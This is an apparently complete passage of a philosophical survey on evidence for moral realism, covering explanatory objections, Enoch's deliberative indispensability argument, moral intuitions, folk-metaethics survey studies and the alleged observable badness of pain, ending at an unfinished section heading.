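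Moral facts may not be needed to explain moral beliefs. Suppose that Alice keeps a promise when it is difficult to do so, and Charles comes to believe that she is good. Her keeping the promise seems to explain his belief completely, so her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation. Philosophers call this an exclusion argument, because one explanation is supposed to exclude the other.

But exclusion arguments can go wrong. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but its being red still matters. Its being red is arguably the better explanation, since it also covers what the pigeon would do if the dot were scarlet. Similarly, Charles may have forgotten what Alice did and remembered only that it was a nice thing to do. Then her goodness might explain his belief better than any description of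 the promise.

The pigeon reply works only if goodness groups acts together in a useful way, as redness groups colours. Sturgeon and other "Cornell realists" think it does. They hold that moral properties consist of natural ones but cannot be identified with any natural property we could describe in non-moral terms. They compare moral properties with psychological states. Every pain is a physical state of some creature's body, and psychologists can say useful things about pain in general even though pains in different creatures may have no physical description in common.

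Judith Thomson, a critic of moral explanations, argued that when someone shouts rudely, the shouting, not the rudeness, causes the effects. According to Cline, Sturgeon replied that the same reasoning would eliminate beliefs, desires and even DNA, because all their effects could be attributed to lower-level physical facts. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only the lowest-level explanation is ever correct, and it means that Harman cannot object merely that other facts underlie the moral ones.

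Moral facts may not have the same place in our explanations as DNA. Psychologists can use beliefs and desires to predict what people will do, and biologists can use DNA to predict what people's children will be like. The Cornell realists offer generalisations such as "honesty engenders trust" and "kindness encourages friendship", along with the claim that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa. These claims are all plausible, but it is less clear that they are about moral properties.

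Cline argues this point using Pekka Väyrynen's work on "thick" concepts, such as *kind*, *lewd* and *oppressive*, which seem to both describe and evaluate. "Thin" concepts like *good* and *wrong* only evaluate. Väyrynen argues that the evaluation is not part of what thick words mean. One of his tests is to turn a statement into a question and see what it still implies. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee" implies both that she drank it and that she feels bad about it. "Does Anna regret drinking instant coffee?" still implies the first but not the second. An implication that survives the change is probably something the speaker takes for granted, not part of what the sentence asserts. Väyrynen thinks the disapproval we hear in a word like "lewd" comes from background assumptions that speakers share.

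If Väyrynen is right, someone who says that oppression caused the protests is citing a descriptive fact, which an error theorist can cite too. Cornell realists could say that this descriptive fact is the moral fact, but that is the kind of reduction they wanted to avoid. Otherwise they have to fall back on thin explanations, the least convincing kind, such as that Mother Teresa won the Nobel Prize because she was good. Cline admits that Väyrynen's account is controversial and does not defend it in detail.

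### The best explanation

Even if moral facts are relevant to some explanations, that may not be enough to justify believing in them. Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, argues that Harman and Sturgeon debated the wrong question. The realist argument was supposed to be that we should believe in whatever our *best* explanations mention, so moral explanations have to be better than their rivals. Leiter thinks nobody has shown that they are.

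Leiter judges explanations by two standards from the philosopher Paul Thagard. A good explanation has consilience, meaning it accounts for many different kinds of fact, and simplicity, meaning it does so without many special assumptions. Leiter thinks explanations from psychology and biology do better on both than appeals to moral facts. His examples include the evolutionary explanation of why people value altruism and Freud's theory of conscience, on which children who give up their early attachment to their parents identify with them more strongly and turn against themselves the aggression they would have liked to direct at others. These theories also explain things that have nothing to do with morality. Leiter says that moral facts appear only in everyday explanations and in the speculations of realist philosophers, and that serious empirical researchers ignore them.

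Freud's theory gives Leiter only weak support, as he partly concedes when he says that assuming it to be basically true is controversial. He adds that even if every naturalistic theory of moral judgement failed, we should not accept moral explanations by default. That seems fair, because if one theory of conscience failed, we would have reason to look for a better one, which need not mention moral facts.

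But a theory of why people have consciences at all does not compete with Sturgeon's explanation of why opposition to slavery grew. Freud's theory cannot explain why it grew when and where it did, since the theory appeals to the influence of parents, whom people had in every century. If slavery got worse, that might be part of the best explanation. This explanation requires only that slaves suffered more or had less chance of freedom, which error theorists and expressivists can accept as easily as realists can. For this history to be evidence for realism, Sturgeon would have to show that the explanation is better if the suffering was also unjust, whatever anyone thought of it.

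Leiter also objects to particular examples. He thinks that saying Hitler acted as he did because he was depraved merely restates what needs explaining. He also thinks that people trust someone because they perceive honesty, not because the person is honest. A convincing swindler wins trust, and an honest person with a shifty manner may not. Realists reply that people often perceive things because they are there, just as South Africans believed that there was racial oppression under apartheid because there was.

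This is true, but Väyrynen's point applies here too. In each case, the indispensable part of the explanation is a fact that anti-realists also accept.

### Does a truth have to explain anything?

Harman assumed that a judgement can be evidence for a moral fact only if the fact helps to explain the judgement. This is false as a general rule about evidence. Smith's staying out in the sun all day is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, but the sunburn does not explain why he stayed out. Evidence only has to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

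The cat's suffering might similarly connect the passer-by's judgement with the wrongness of the act, since it causes her judgement and, according to realists, also makes the act wrong. Her judgement would then be a sign of wrongness even though the wrongness did not cause it. But we believe that sun causes sunburn because we have seen people get burned. We have never separately observed that suffering makes acts wrong, so we could treat her judgement as a sign of wrongness only if we already had some reason to accept a moral principle about suffering. Harman's rule was too strict, but realists still have to explain where such a reason comes from.

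Philosophers who object to moral realism on explanatory grounds usually demand that moral facts explain something if we are to know about them, if they are to be facts at all, or if they are to be objective. The second requirement is implausible, since there was some exact number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he crossed the Rubicon, and that number presumably explains nothing anyone has observed. *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism* (Tropman 2013) examines several of the usual reasons for the demand and finds that none reveals a special problem for realists. Tropman still thinks explanation bears on realism, and she offers her own account, on which the objection makes sense but realists may be able to answer it.

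Tropman objects that the first version takes for granted what it is supposed to test. A sceptic might say that we may believe Alice's act was just only if its being just explains why Charles believes that it was. Tropman answers that there is no point in explaining Charles's belief unless it is already credible, and the sceptic is questioning whether such beliefs are credible.

Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, argues that this objection fails, in part because it is easy to confuse what Charles believes with the fact that he believes it. The sceptic wants an explanation of the second, which is an ordinary psychological fact. Suppose a patient with a high fever is convinced that insects are crawling on his back, and his doctor at first gives this no credence. She can still ask why he is convinced, and if she looks and finds insects, his belief becomes credible. A sceptic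 can likewise ask for an explanation of moral beliefs without assuming anything in their favour.

So it makes sense to ask whether moral facts explain moral beliefs. If they did, this would be strong evidence for realism. Otherwise, realists need another reason to believe in moral facts, and they could look for one in mathematics.

### Numbers

Numbers do not cause anything, but physicists use mathematics whenever they explain what they observe, and Harman thought that observation therefore indirectly supported mathematics. Philosophers call this the indispensability argument and usually credit it to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. According to the argument, we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without, which includes numbers as well as electrons.

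One reply is that physicists could rewrite their theories without mentioning numbers, even if this would be extremely inconvenient. Another is that we should believe only in the parts of a theory that cause what we see. Quine answered the second reply with holism, the view that evidence supports a theory as a whole. On this view, an experiment that confirms a theory confirms the mathematics in it along with the electrons.

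Harman did not think this argument could help moral realists, because scientists never seem to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation. Enoch accepts this point about explanation, but he thinks explaining things is not the only activity that entitles people to believe in what it requires.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch (2007), in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, argues that normative truths, meaning truths about what people have reason to do, are indispensable to deliberation. Someone who is wondering whether to take a job abroad may want to go and also want to stay. She is not trying to predict which desire will win. She is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, and in doing this, Enoch thinks, she assumes that there is an answer that does not depend on her. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative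 Indispensability*, sets out the argument as Enoch developed it in a later book, roughly as follows:

1. If something is indispensable to an activity that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

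Here, something is "indispensable" to an activity if getting rid of it would remove, or at least greatly weaken, our reason for engaging in the activity. Scientists cannot do research without enough sleep, but Enoch counts sleep only as a condition that makes research possible. Electrons are not indispensable in themselves either, since physicists might replace them in their theories with something better and science would carry on. But physicists could not give up the belief that whatever their best explanations mention is likely to exist.

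Why should we believe that the best explanations are usually true, when they might have been usually false? Enoch answers that we cannot rationally stop trying to understand the world, and that inferring the truth of the best explanation is the only method that gives us any chance of succeeding. He thinks this is enough to justify using the method, even though we cannot prove that it works. He then asks why being indispensable to deliberation can't also justify a belief, if being indispensable to explanation can.

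Worsnip thinks this is because people actually use inference to the best explanation as part of explaining things, but don't use the inference "I must assume this in order to deliberate, so it exists" when they deliberate. The woman choosing a job compares salaries and thinks about her friends, and she can decide without drawing any conclusion about metaethics. So even if Enoch is right that we may trust any method that an unavoidable activity requires, deliberation does not require this one. It may well require ordinary reasoning about what to do, but that is different from inferring that there are normative truths because we need them.

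McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, argue that Enoch is wrong about what justifies belief. They imagine a demon who sings terribly and threatens to torture every sentient being unless Hallie believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. She clearly ought to make herself believe it, but she still has no evidence that it is true. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that whatever justifies a belief must have some positive connection with its truth, and that a belief's being needed for deliberation has no such connection.

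Their second case compares an ordinary woman, Sally, with Sparky, an artificial thinker with the same senses, memories and powers of reasoning. Sparky hears the same moral arguments as Sally and finds the same ones convincing, but it cannot deliberate about what to do. Enoch's theory implies that Sally has a justification that Sparky lacks for believing in moral facts. This seems very odd, since the two have almost exactly the same evidence.

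Enoch can fairly ask how inference to the best explanation is connected to truth. McPherson and Plunkett don't offer a theory of this connection, but they point out that most attempts to justify the method try to show that it is reliable or that it is a responsible way to pursue the truth. We can see that the method has a better record than wishful thinking without first refuting the most radical sceptic.

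The comparison with electrons looks weakest when we ask what would be different if electrons or normative truths did not exist. Without electrons, many experiments would have come out differently, but without normative truths, people would still have to make choices and, if Enoch is right about deliberation, would still assume that there were such truths. We are therefore about as likely to make this assumption whether or not it is true. Similarly, many people find that they cannot deliberate without assuming that more than one option is really open to them. We may have free will of this kind, but needing to assume it is not evidence that we do.

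Enoch might reply that he never meant to offer evidence in this sense. Any evidence for inference to the best explanation relies on that method or on some equally basic one, so we have to start by trusting it, and he thinks we have to start with normative truths too. Read this way, his argument would give someone a reason to begin with more confidence in normative truths, which raises the prior odds of realism. It would not affect the likelihood ratio, so no observation about deliberation would count as further evidence for those truths.

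Numbers raise some of the same difficulty, since it is hard to say what we would observe differently without them. But a defender of numbers can appeal to holism and argue that experiments confirming a theory also confirm the mathematics in it. Replying to two philosophers who had compared his argument with the mathematical one, Enoch maintains in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* that an indispensability argument does not need holism as a premise. That may be so, but without holism he cannot draw on any of the support that experiments give to mathematics.

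A more recent version of the argument is meant to restore the link with truth. Kelley argues in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* that creatures like us need to believe in robust normative facts to inquire successfully, and that this need justifies the belief. Since inquirers are trying to find the truth, this version avoids the worry about Hallie better than Enoch's does. But it is most plausible for facts about what we ought to believe or investigate. A scientist who thinks she ought to follow the evidence does not obviously need to think that lying or torture is wrong.

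Enoch's argument has the same limitation. He told Marshall that he has no positive argument for moral realism, only one for normative truths in general, and that people who also believe in moral truths should then take those to be robust too. His argument also supports realism only if deliberation requires stance-independent truths. A constructivist choosing between two jobs can try to work out what she would choose after ideally careful reflection, and she can get this wrong. McPherson and Plunkett doubt that a naturalist realist would find it any harder to deliberate than a robust realist would.

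## Are moral intuitions evidence?

People who think that torturing babies is wrong usually think so because the act seems wrong when they consider it, not because of an argument about explanation or deliberation. Philosophers call this kind of seeming an intuition, and many realists regard intuitions as their main evidence.

Huemer defends this use of intuitions with a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism* says that if something seems true to a person, that alone gives the person some justification for believing it, as long as there is no reason for doubt. The principle covers what people seem to see or remember, as well as intellectual seemings, such as the impression that nothing can be completely blue and red at the same time. Huemer classifies moral intuitions as intellectual seemings.

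A seeming differs from a belief because something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, torture can seem wrong to an error theorist who believes that nothing is wrong. The distinction matters because a belief would be poor evidence for its own truth.

*Debate* compares moral intuition with seeing a table. Someone who sees a table should believe it is there unless they have reason to think they are hallucinating, and they do not first have to prove that their eyes work. *Debate* argues that the same applies to the intuition that torturing babies is wrong. It expresses even more confidence in that intuition than in the table's existence, because hallucinating a table seems more likely than being mistaken about torturing babies.

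Someone who doubts that the table is there can touch it or put a cup on it, and either test could show that it isn't there. Someone can also check a moral intuition against other intuitions and other people's views, but neither would expose a mistake that everyone shared. Huemer's principle does not require a test that would, so this difference does not refute it. But it does mean that confidence in the table can grow quickly after the first glance in a way that confidence in a moral intuition cannot.

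### Do critics of intuition rely on it too?

Huemer argues that people who reject his principle undermine their own position. He thinks every belief that could be justified ultimately rests on how things seem. A belief is justified only if what it rests on can justify it. So if seemings justify nothing, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings justify nothing.

In an example from *Debate*, critics of intuition point out that people often judge two things happening together to be more probable than one of them happening. According to the essay, the critics know this is a mistake only because, on reflection, it seems that it must be one. This is partly right, but anyone can also check by counting, since no pack of cards contains more red kings than kings.

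Laurence BonJour objected that Huemer's argument shows only that *some* seemings justify beliefs. A critic who trusts her eyes, her memory and logic, but not her moral intuitions, does not contradict herself. Huemer can ask why she excludes moral intuitions. If she says that her eyes have proved reliable, he can reply that she used her eyes to find that out. He also thinks that requiring evidence of reliability for every source of justification leads to an endless regress, because that evidence would come from a source whose reliability also needs evidence.

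This reply works well against someone who refuses to trust anything without proof. It works less well against someone who starts by trusting everything, including moral intuitions, and then notices that sight and touch confirm each other while nothing independent confirms moral intuitions.

Other critics worry that the principle counts too many beliefs as justified. Suppose a brain malfunction makes it just seem to someone looking at a walnut tree that the tree was planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that she would have some justification for believing this if she had no reason to doubt it. He adds that any real person would have a reason, since people know they cannot tell a tree's planting date by looking. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay in defence of moral realism, restricts the principle to what seems true to competent observers after careful reflection. This excludes the belief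 about the tree, but applying the restriction to morality requires a way to identify competent observers without assuming which moral intuitions are correct.

Appearances can also conflict, each giving a reason to doubt the other. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that only justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances can break the deadlock. If so, not all justification comes from appearances. The paper recommends a weaker version of phenomenal conservatism, which is all moral realists need as long as it still covers moral intuitions.

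Even the full principle doesn't specify how much justification a seeming provides, and it allows for undercutting defeaters, like the report that the neighbour runs her lamp on a timer. An intuition therefore supports realism only to the extent that people would be less likely to have it if realism were false, and that extent varies from one intuition to another.

### Two intuitions

*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* asks readers to consider whether torturing infants for fun is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if everyone thought otherwise. The first claim can seem true to people who doubt the second, and realism in the full sense requires a further step.

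| What seems true | Who can accept it |
|---|---|
| Torturing babies is wrong | Everyone except error theorists |
| It would be wrong even if everyone approved of it | Realists, many constructivists, and expressivists who use the words to express disapproval |
| It would be wrong even if no mind, actual or idealised, would condemn it | Realists, and perhaps expressivists in the same way as before |

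The first intuition, like the passer-by's reaction to the burning cat, is almost worthless as evidence for realism, because creatures who love their children and feel distress at the sight of pain would surely have it whether or not realism is true.

Crude relativists deny the second intuition, so it bears more directly on realism. But a constructivist can agree that torture would be wrong in a world where everyone approved of it, since ideal contractors would still prohibit it. Only the third claim separates realism from constructivism, and one's reaction to it is hard to interpret. Few people have a clear impression of what would be wrong if even a perfectly informed and impartial judge had no objection.

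The same essay offers another case. Long before anyone had moral beliefs, dinosaurs had their throats torn out by other dinosaurs, and it seems obvious that this was bad. This rules out the view that badness requires someone at the time to believe in it. It does not rule out a view on which pain is bad because the animal in pain hates it, or because an ideal observer looking back would. (Whether people directly observe the badness of their own pain is a separate argument.)

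Even if realism is false, people might have the second intuition because they judge imagined worlds by the attitudes they actually have. Someone who imagines a world in which everyone loves the taste of vomit may still find it disgusting, because she is judging it by her own tastes. She would be wrong to conclude that vomit is disgusting regardless of anyone's tastes.

A realist can reply that people give up this reaction when they think about it. They soon agree that vomit would not be disgusting to those who loved it, or that there is no further question about whether it is "really" disgusting. Most will not say anything similar about torture. Anti-realists can explain this difference too. People have far more reason to care what strangers do to babies than what strangers enjoy eating, so an attitude that condemns torture regardless of the torturer's own opinion is useful. Evolution might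 also have favoured such attitudes.

*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) proposes that calling a moral claim objective signals that the speaker will not tolerate disagreement, while giving a relativist answer signals that the speaker will. In the paper's experiments, participants saw relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character, but saw objectivists as more morally serious. When participants tried to impress someone with their answers, those answers depended on whether that person agreed with them about the moral issue.

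However, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect on their answers. The researchers suggest that either this did not make participants worry about their reputations, or such worries influence answers less than expected. The theory is also better suited to explaining what people say than what seems true to them in private.

Suppose the second intuition has a probability of 0.8 if realism is true and people can detect moral facts, and 0.5 in every other case. Suppose also that, if realism is true, the chance that people can detect moral facts is again 0.6. The likelihood ratio for having the intuition is then 0.68 divided by 0.5, or about 1.4, and the ratio for lacking it is 0.32 divided by 0.5, or about 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters how many people have the intuition.

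### Asking people about disagreement

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. Later, the researchers picked statements about which each student had a strong view, told the student that another participant disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

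Goodwin and Darley counted a response as fully objective if the student called the statement true or false and also thought the other person was mistaken. Half of the 100 responses about ethics were fully objective. On a scale from 1 to 3, ethical statements scored 2.56 on average, compared with 2.91 for facts, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste.

In a second experiment, with 76 participants, they replaced "true, false or an opinion" with a question about whether there could be a correct answer. This time 70% of the responses about ethics were fully objective, and the average score was not significantly lower than for facts.

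The results varied greatly across moral issues. In the first experiment, 68% of the students said it was true that opening fire on a crowded street was wrong, but only 2% said it was true that abortion was permissible. Strength of agreement does not explain all of this variation. Students agreed very strongly that anonymous donations to charity were good, but only 36% called this true. Only 13 of the 50 students put all the ethical statements in the same category.

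Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, argues that these experiments did not measure belief in realism. A cultural relativist can call a moral statement true, meaning that it fits the dominant beliefs in her culture, and can say that someone in her culture who disagrees is mistaken. Goodwin and Darley's participants were supposedly disagreeing with others in the same study, so a relativist could have given fully objective answers throughout.

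### Offering people the philosophers' options

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to fix these problems. They first taught participants the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether they understood it. They recruited 172 people through Amazon's online labour market and the College of Charleston, then dropped 55 who had rushed, failed attention checks or given poor explanations, leaving 117.

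Some tasks concerned morality in general. Participants chose among descriptions of realism, divine command theory, relativism and other views. They also said whether moral facts were most like discoveries, divine commandments, inventions or illusions, and whether morality was most like science, religion, convention, taste, superstition or exclamations. Other tasks concerned ten specific statements, including ones about racial discrimination, adultery and the death penalty.

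The researchers also asked about disagreements. If a participant said that only one of two people from the same culture could be right, they asked about two people from different cultures, and then about two people to whom God had given different commands. They counted a participant as a secular realist if, in all three cases, the participant said that only one person could be right.

On average, 77% of the responses about morality in general were anti-realist, as were 89% of those about particular statements. Pölzler and Wright counted the view that morality depends on God's will as realism. Without that view, realism accounted for 13% of the general responses and 8% of the particular ones. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on one's culture or on the individual. Nobody gave consistently realist answers, and 59 people gave consistently anti-realist ones.

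### Why do the methods disagree?

Part of the difference comes from scoring. Pölzler and Wright rescored their data, counting as a realist everyone who thought that only one of two people from the same culture could be right. The share of realist responses in the particular disagreements rose from 11% to 40%. That is still well below the 70% in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, so there must be other reasons too.

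Goodwin and Darley told participants that someone disagreed with them. Participants who said that this person was mistaken may just have been standing by their own moral views. Pölzler and Wright described a disagreement between two other people and asked participants to set their moral views aside. This makes it less likely that participants were merely condemning someone, but it may also have suppressed the intuition that realists have in mind. That intuition comes from thinking about a terrible act and finding that no amount of approval would make it acceptable.

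The choice of acts also matters. Pölzler and Wright did not ask about murder, rape or torture, and they accept that this may have lowered the number of realist responses. Only 20% of their participants chose a description of realism that said a wrong act would still be wrong even if they or most of their culture thought it wasn't. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* reports its own Twitter poll, in which 82.6% agreed that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so. An informal poll is weak evidence about the public, but the gap is so large that the example of torture probably accounts for some of it.

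Someone could easily give both answers, thinking that most morality is a matter of culture but that torturing babies is wrong whatever any culture thinks. Pölzler argues that people with mixed views like this are not realists, because traditional realists assume that all moral sentences work the same way. That may be right about traditional theories of moral language. But realism in the sense used here is true if even one fundamental moral truth is stance-independent, so the intuition about torture is the relevant one.

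The answer options may also have biased the results towards anti-realism. In the task that described the theories, four of the six options were anti-realist, so random choices would produce 67% anti-realist answers, and the actual figure was 68%. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge this potential problem, but it cannot explain all the results. In the task about discoveries and inventions, three of the five options were anti-realist, so random choices would produce 60% anti-realist answers, but the actual figure was 76%. In a separate study, they also found that people answered their disagreement questions sensibly on other topics, giving mostly realist answers about science and mostly anti-realist answers about personal preferences.

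Defenders of realism sometimes suspect that people who lack the second intuition have misunderstood the question. This suspicion has some support, since only 35% of the students in Pölzler and Wright's study sorted every example correctly at the first attempt, although all but three participants could say what distinguishes moral claims from claims about morality. But better understanding would not necessarily produce more realists.

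### Torture by aliens and other hard cases

Disagreements between very different cultures are a better test because they can separate realists from cultural relativists. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues found that people gave more relativist answers as the cultures grew further apart. In one case, a man tests his new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that if two people disagreed about the stabbing, at least one must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both people were American, 4.4 when one came from an isolated culture in the Amazon, and 3.2 when one was an alien with a very different psychology.

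Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants were not imagining a real moral disagreement, perhaps because they assumed that the alien thought the victim had consented, or that the stabbing was a punishment. Answers to follow-up questions supported this suspicion. When the researchers changed the design to prevent such misunderstandings, rates of objectivism were high, and people's answers depended on whether they thought the harm was unjust.

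This is the best evidence here that many people have the second intuition about clear cases of injustice. It counts against the idea that ordinary people are relativists about everything. But it does not show that they reject constructivism, because someone who thinks ideal judges would condemn the stabbing can also say the alien is mistaken.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective* reported that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to ethical statements in very similar ways. How strongly people held an opinion and how much their society agreed about it both affected their answers.

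Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people became more likely to call a moral claim objective when they were led to think that more people accepted it. This is awkward for realists, because if people were perceiving that an act would be wrong regardless of what anyone thought, we would not expect the number who thought so to make a difference. A realist can answer that agreement is often a sign of a fact to agree about. That would be a sensible inference, but it would mean that some apparent intuitions of objectivity are conclusions drawn from popularity.

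Many realists would say that these surveys matter little. David Brink insisted that his appeal to common sense was a claim about what moral thought and practice presuppose, not a prediction about an opinion poll. People argue about abortion as if there were an answer to find, whatever they tell a researcher about metaethics. Pölzler and Wright reply that realists have offered little evidence that moral thought and practice have these presuppositions, and that early attempts to measure less reflective intuitions also point towards anti-realism. People may not have a definite view until someone explains the question.

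Constructivists would also expect people to argue as if there were an answer. The surveys therefore weaken the claim that everyone starts out as a realist, but give little support to the opposite claim. Multiplying a small likelihood ratio by itself for each person surveyed would overstate the evidence, because people learn how to talk about morality from one another and their answers are therefore not independent.

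### What do philosophers think?

Philosophers have spent more time on the question than most survey participants. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes two surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. The first, in 2009, went to all regular faculty members at 99 philosophy departments, most of them leading departments in English-speaking countries. About 56% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In 2020, the figures were about 62% and 26%. The second survey covered a wider group of philosophers, so the rise in support for realism does not show that individual philosophers changed their minds.

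*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* treats this majority as evidence that realism is true, and as a sign that experts share the intuitions behind it. But the surveys did not define "moral realism", so a constructivist who uses the term in its weaker sense could have called herself a realist. The figures therefore probably overstate support for stance-independence, by an unknown amount.

Expert opinion is most useful where experts can learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, but a philosopher who is wrong about moral realism may never find out, and may be praised for decades for defending the view skillfully. Philosophers are still better than most people at noticing bad arguments and confused questions, so their opinion is some evidence. But a reader who has already considered the arguments that persuaded them should give their opinion less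 additional weight, because counting it in full would count the same arguments twice.

Philosophers' intuitions may also come from their theories. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and the belief makes his face look angry to her. If she then treats the way his face looks as evidence that he is angry, she is supporting her belief with one of its own effects. Similarly, someone who has defended realism for years may come to feel more strongly that torture is wrong independently of what anyone thinks. An anti-realist's sense of that independence could fade in the same way. Defenders of Huemer's principle can still say that Jill is justified if she is unaware of her belief's influence, but anyone who knows about such an influence has a reason for doubt.

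Selection into philosophy could produce a realist majority by itself. Suppose that 45% of students have realist intuitions, and that these students are twice as likely as the others to become philosophers, perhaps because moral philosophy seems more worthwhile if there is something to discover. About 62% of philosophers would then have realist intuitions, the same as the share who favoured realism in 2020, even if nobody had learned anything from studying the subject. Selection may also work in the other direction, since philosophy also attracts people who enjoy doubting common sense.

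A study that followed students from their first course onwards and recorded who changed their minds would be more informative. If many committed anti-realists became realists after studying the arguments and few students moved the other way, selection could not easily explain the shift, though their teachers' opinions might.

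## Is the badness of pain directly observed?

Someone with a migraine seems to notice that it is bad in the same way she notices that the pain is throbbing and on the left side of her head. She does not first have to imagine a case and consult her intuitions about it. Some realists think that she is observing a fact about value, and that the observation does not depend on moral theory or upbringing.

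Harman could not see how the wrongness of burning a cat could affect an onlooker. But if badness is one of the felt qualities of a migraine, his challenge can be answered for pain, because the badness can help cause the sufferer's belief that the migraine is bad, just as the throbbing helps cause her belief that it throbs.

### Sinhababu's argument

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that people should give up every moral belief except that pleasure is good, that displeasure is bad, and whatever follows from these. He starts with moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats the killings as a small part of a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks history is full of such cases, and that whenever people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one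 side is wrong. He concludes that whatever produces most moral beliefs, such as ordinary intuition, must be unreliable.

A later essay, Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, gives a shorter version of the argument:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection, or attending to what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
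3. No other process reliably produces moral beliefs unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Sinhababu's case for widespread error assumes realism, so the first and third premises can't support realism. He sets aside constructivism and expressivism, whose defenders can deny that one side of every moral disagreement is mistaken. Any evidence for realism has to come from the second premise.

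Sinhababu defends that premise on the grounds that introspection is reliable about other features of experience. People can tell that seeing a lemon is a bright experience and that hearing a sound involves some volume. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher known for doubting introspection, accepts that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu compares trusting introspection about pleasure's goodness to Galileo trusting his telescope when it showed moons around Jupiter. Galileo had reason to trust it because it had been accurate about distant things on earth.

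But introspection can be reliable about how strong a pain is and where it seems to be without being reliable about its value, just as a telescope can accurately show a distant ship's shape without showing who owns it. Sinhababu adds that natural selection would have favoured accurate introspection, since creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings. This is a much better reason to trust people about whether they are in pain than about whether pain is objectively bad, because an animal that avoids injury will survive equally well whether or not its pain is objectively bad.

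### Is feeling bad the same as being bad?

When someone says that a migraine feels bad, they may mean only that it is unpleasant, and an error theorist can agree with that. Realists need the further claim that its unpleasantness is a kind of badness.

Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, claims that people directly observe the badness of pain. She later defended the same approach in a book, *The feeling of value* (2016), as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Hewitt thinks that pain, grief, fear and the taste of a disliked food all share one such quality, that this quality is intrinsic badness, and that people get their concept of badness from feeling it. If so, an experience with this quality would be bad in itself by definition, even if it does some good overall.

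Hewitt cites experiments by Michel Cabanac as evidence of a shared quality. People rated experiences as different as being cold and playing a video game on a single scale of pleasure and displeasure. When they later had to trade one against the other, they tended to choose whatever gave the highest total. Hewitt accepts that this doesn't prove the experiences share a felt quality, since people can also compare a holiday with a new car by how much they want each.

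She also argues that the unpleasantness of pain is more than a tendency to avoid it. People with severed spinal cords can pull a leg away from something harmful while reporting no pain. One patient smiled and laughed when a researcher stimulated a supposed pleasure region of her brain, but one day she angrily said that she did not enjoy it at all. These cases are good evidence that people can behave as if they feel pain or pleasure when they don't, but they do not show that these feelings are perceptions of value.

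G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is a problem for any definition of this kind. Someone who understands the words can still ask whether pleasure is good, which would be odd if pleasure were good by definition. Hewitt replies that people who ask this are often thinking of a pleasure's effects. That may explain doubts about the pleasures of heroin. But an error theorist can set all effects aside and still doubt that the unpleasantness of a migraine gives anyone a reason to do anything.

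Sinhababu analyses good states of affairs as those that hope and delight represent accurately, and bad ones as those that horror and sorrow represent accurately. He proposes that these feelings represent things by resembling them. For example, horror at the outbreak of a war is accurate because horror is unpleasant and so is the suffering the war will cause. On this account, pleasure is good because hope and delight resemble it and so represent it accurately.

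Nobody could learn this by introspection alone, because it depends on a theory of what feelings represent. Sinhababu states that theory but leaves its defense for another occasion. The theory also has odd results. For example, if a man's friends betray him and nobody ever suffers as a result, horror at the betrayal would be inaccurate.

The argument from pain is even harder for robust realists to use, because they hold that the badness of a migraine is a non-natural property distinct from the migraine itself. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), objects that direct acquaintance with an experience would not give anyone access to such a property. If the property causes nothing, the sufferer would believe her migraine was bad whether or not it had the property. The argument therefore helps only realists who, like Sinhababu, identify badness with something in the experience itself.

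### Does one person's pain give everyone a reason?

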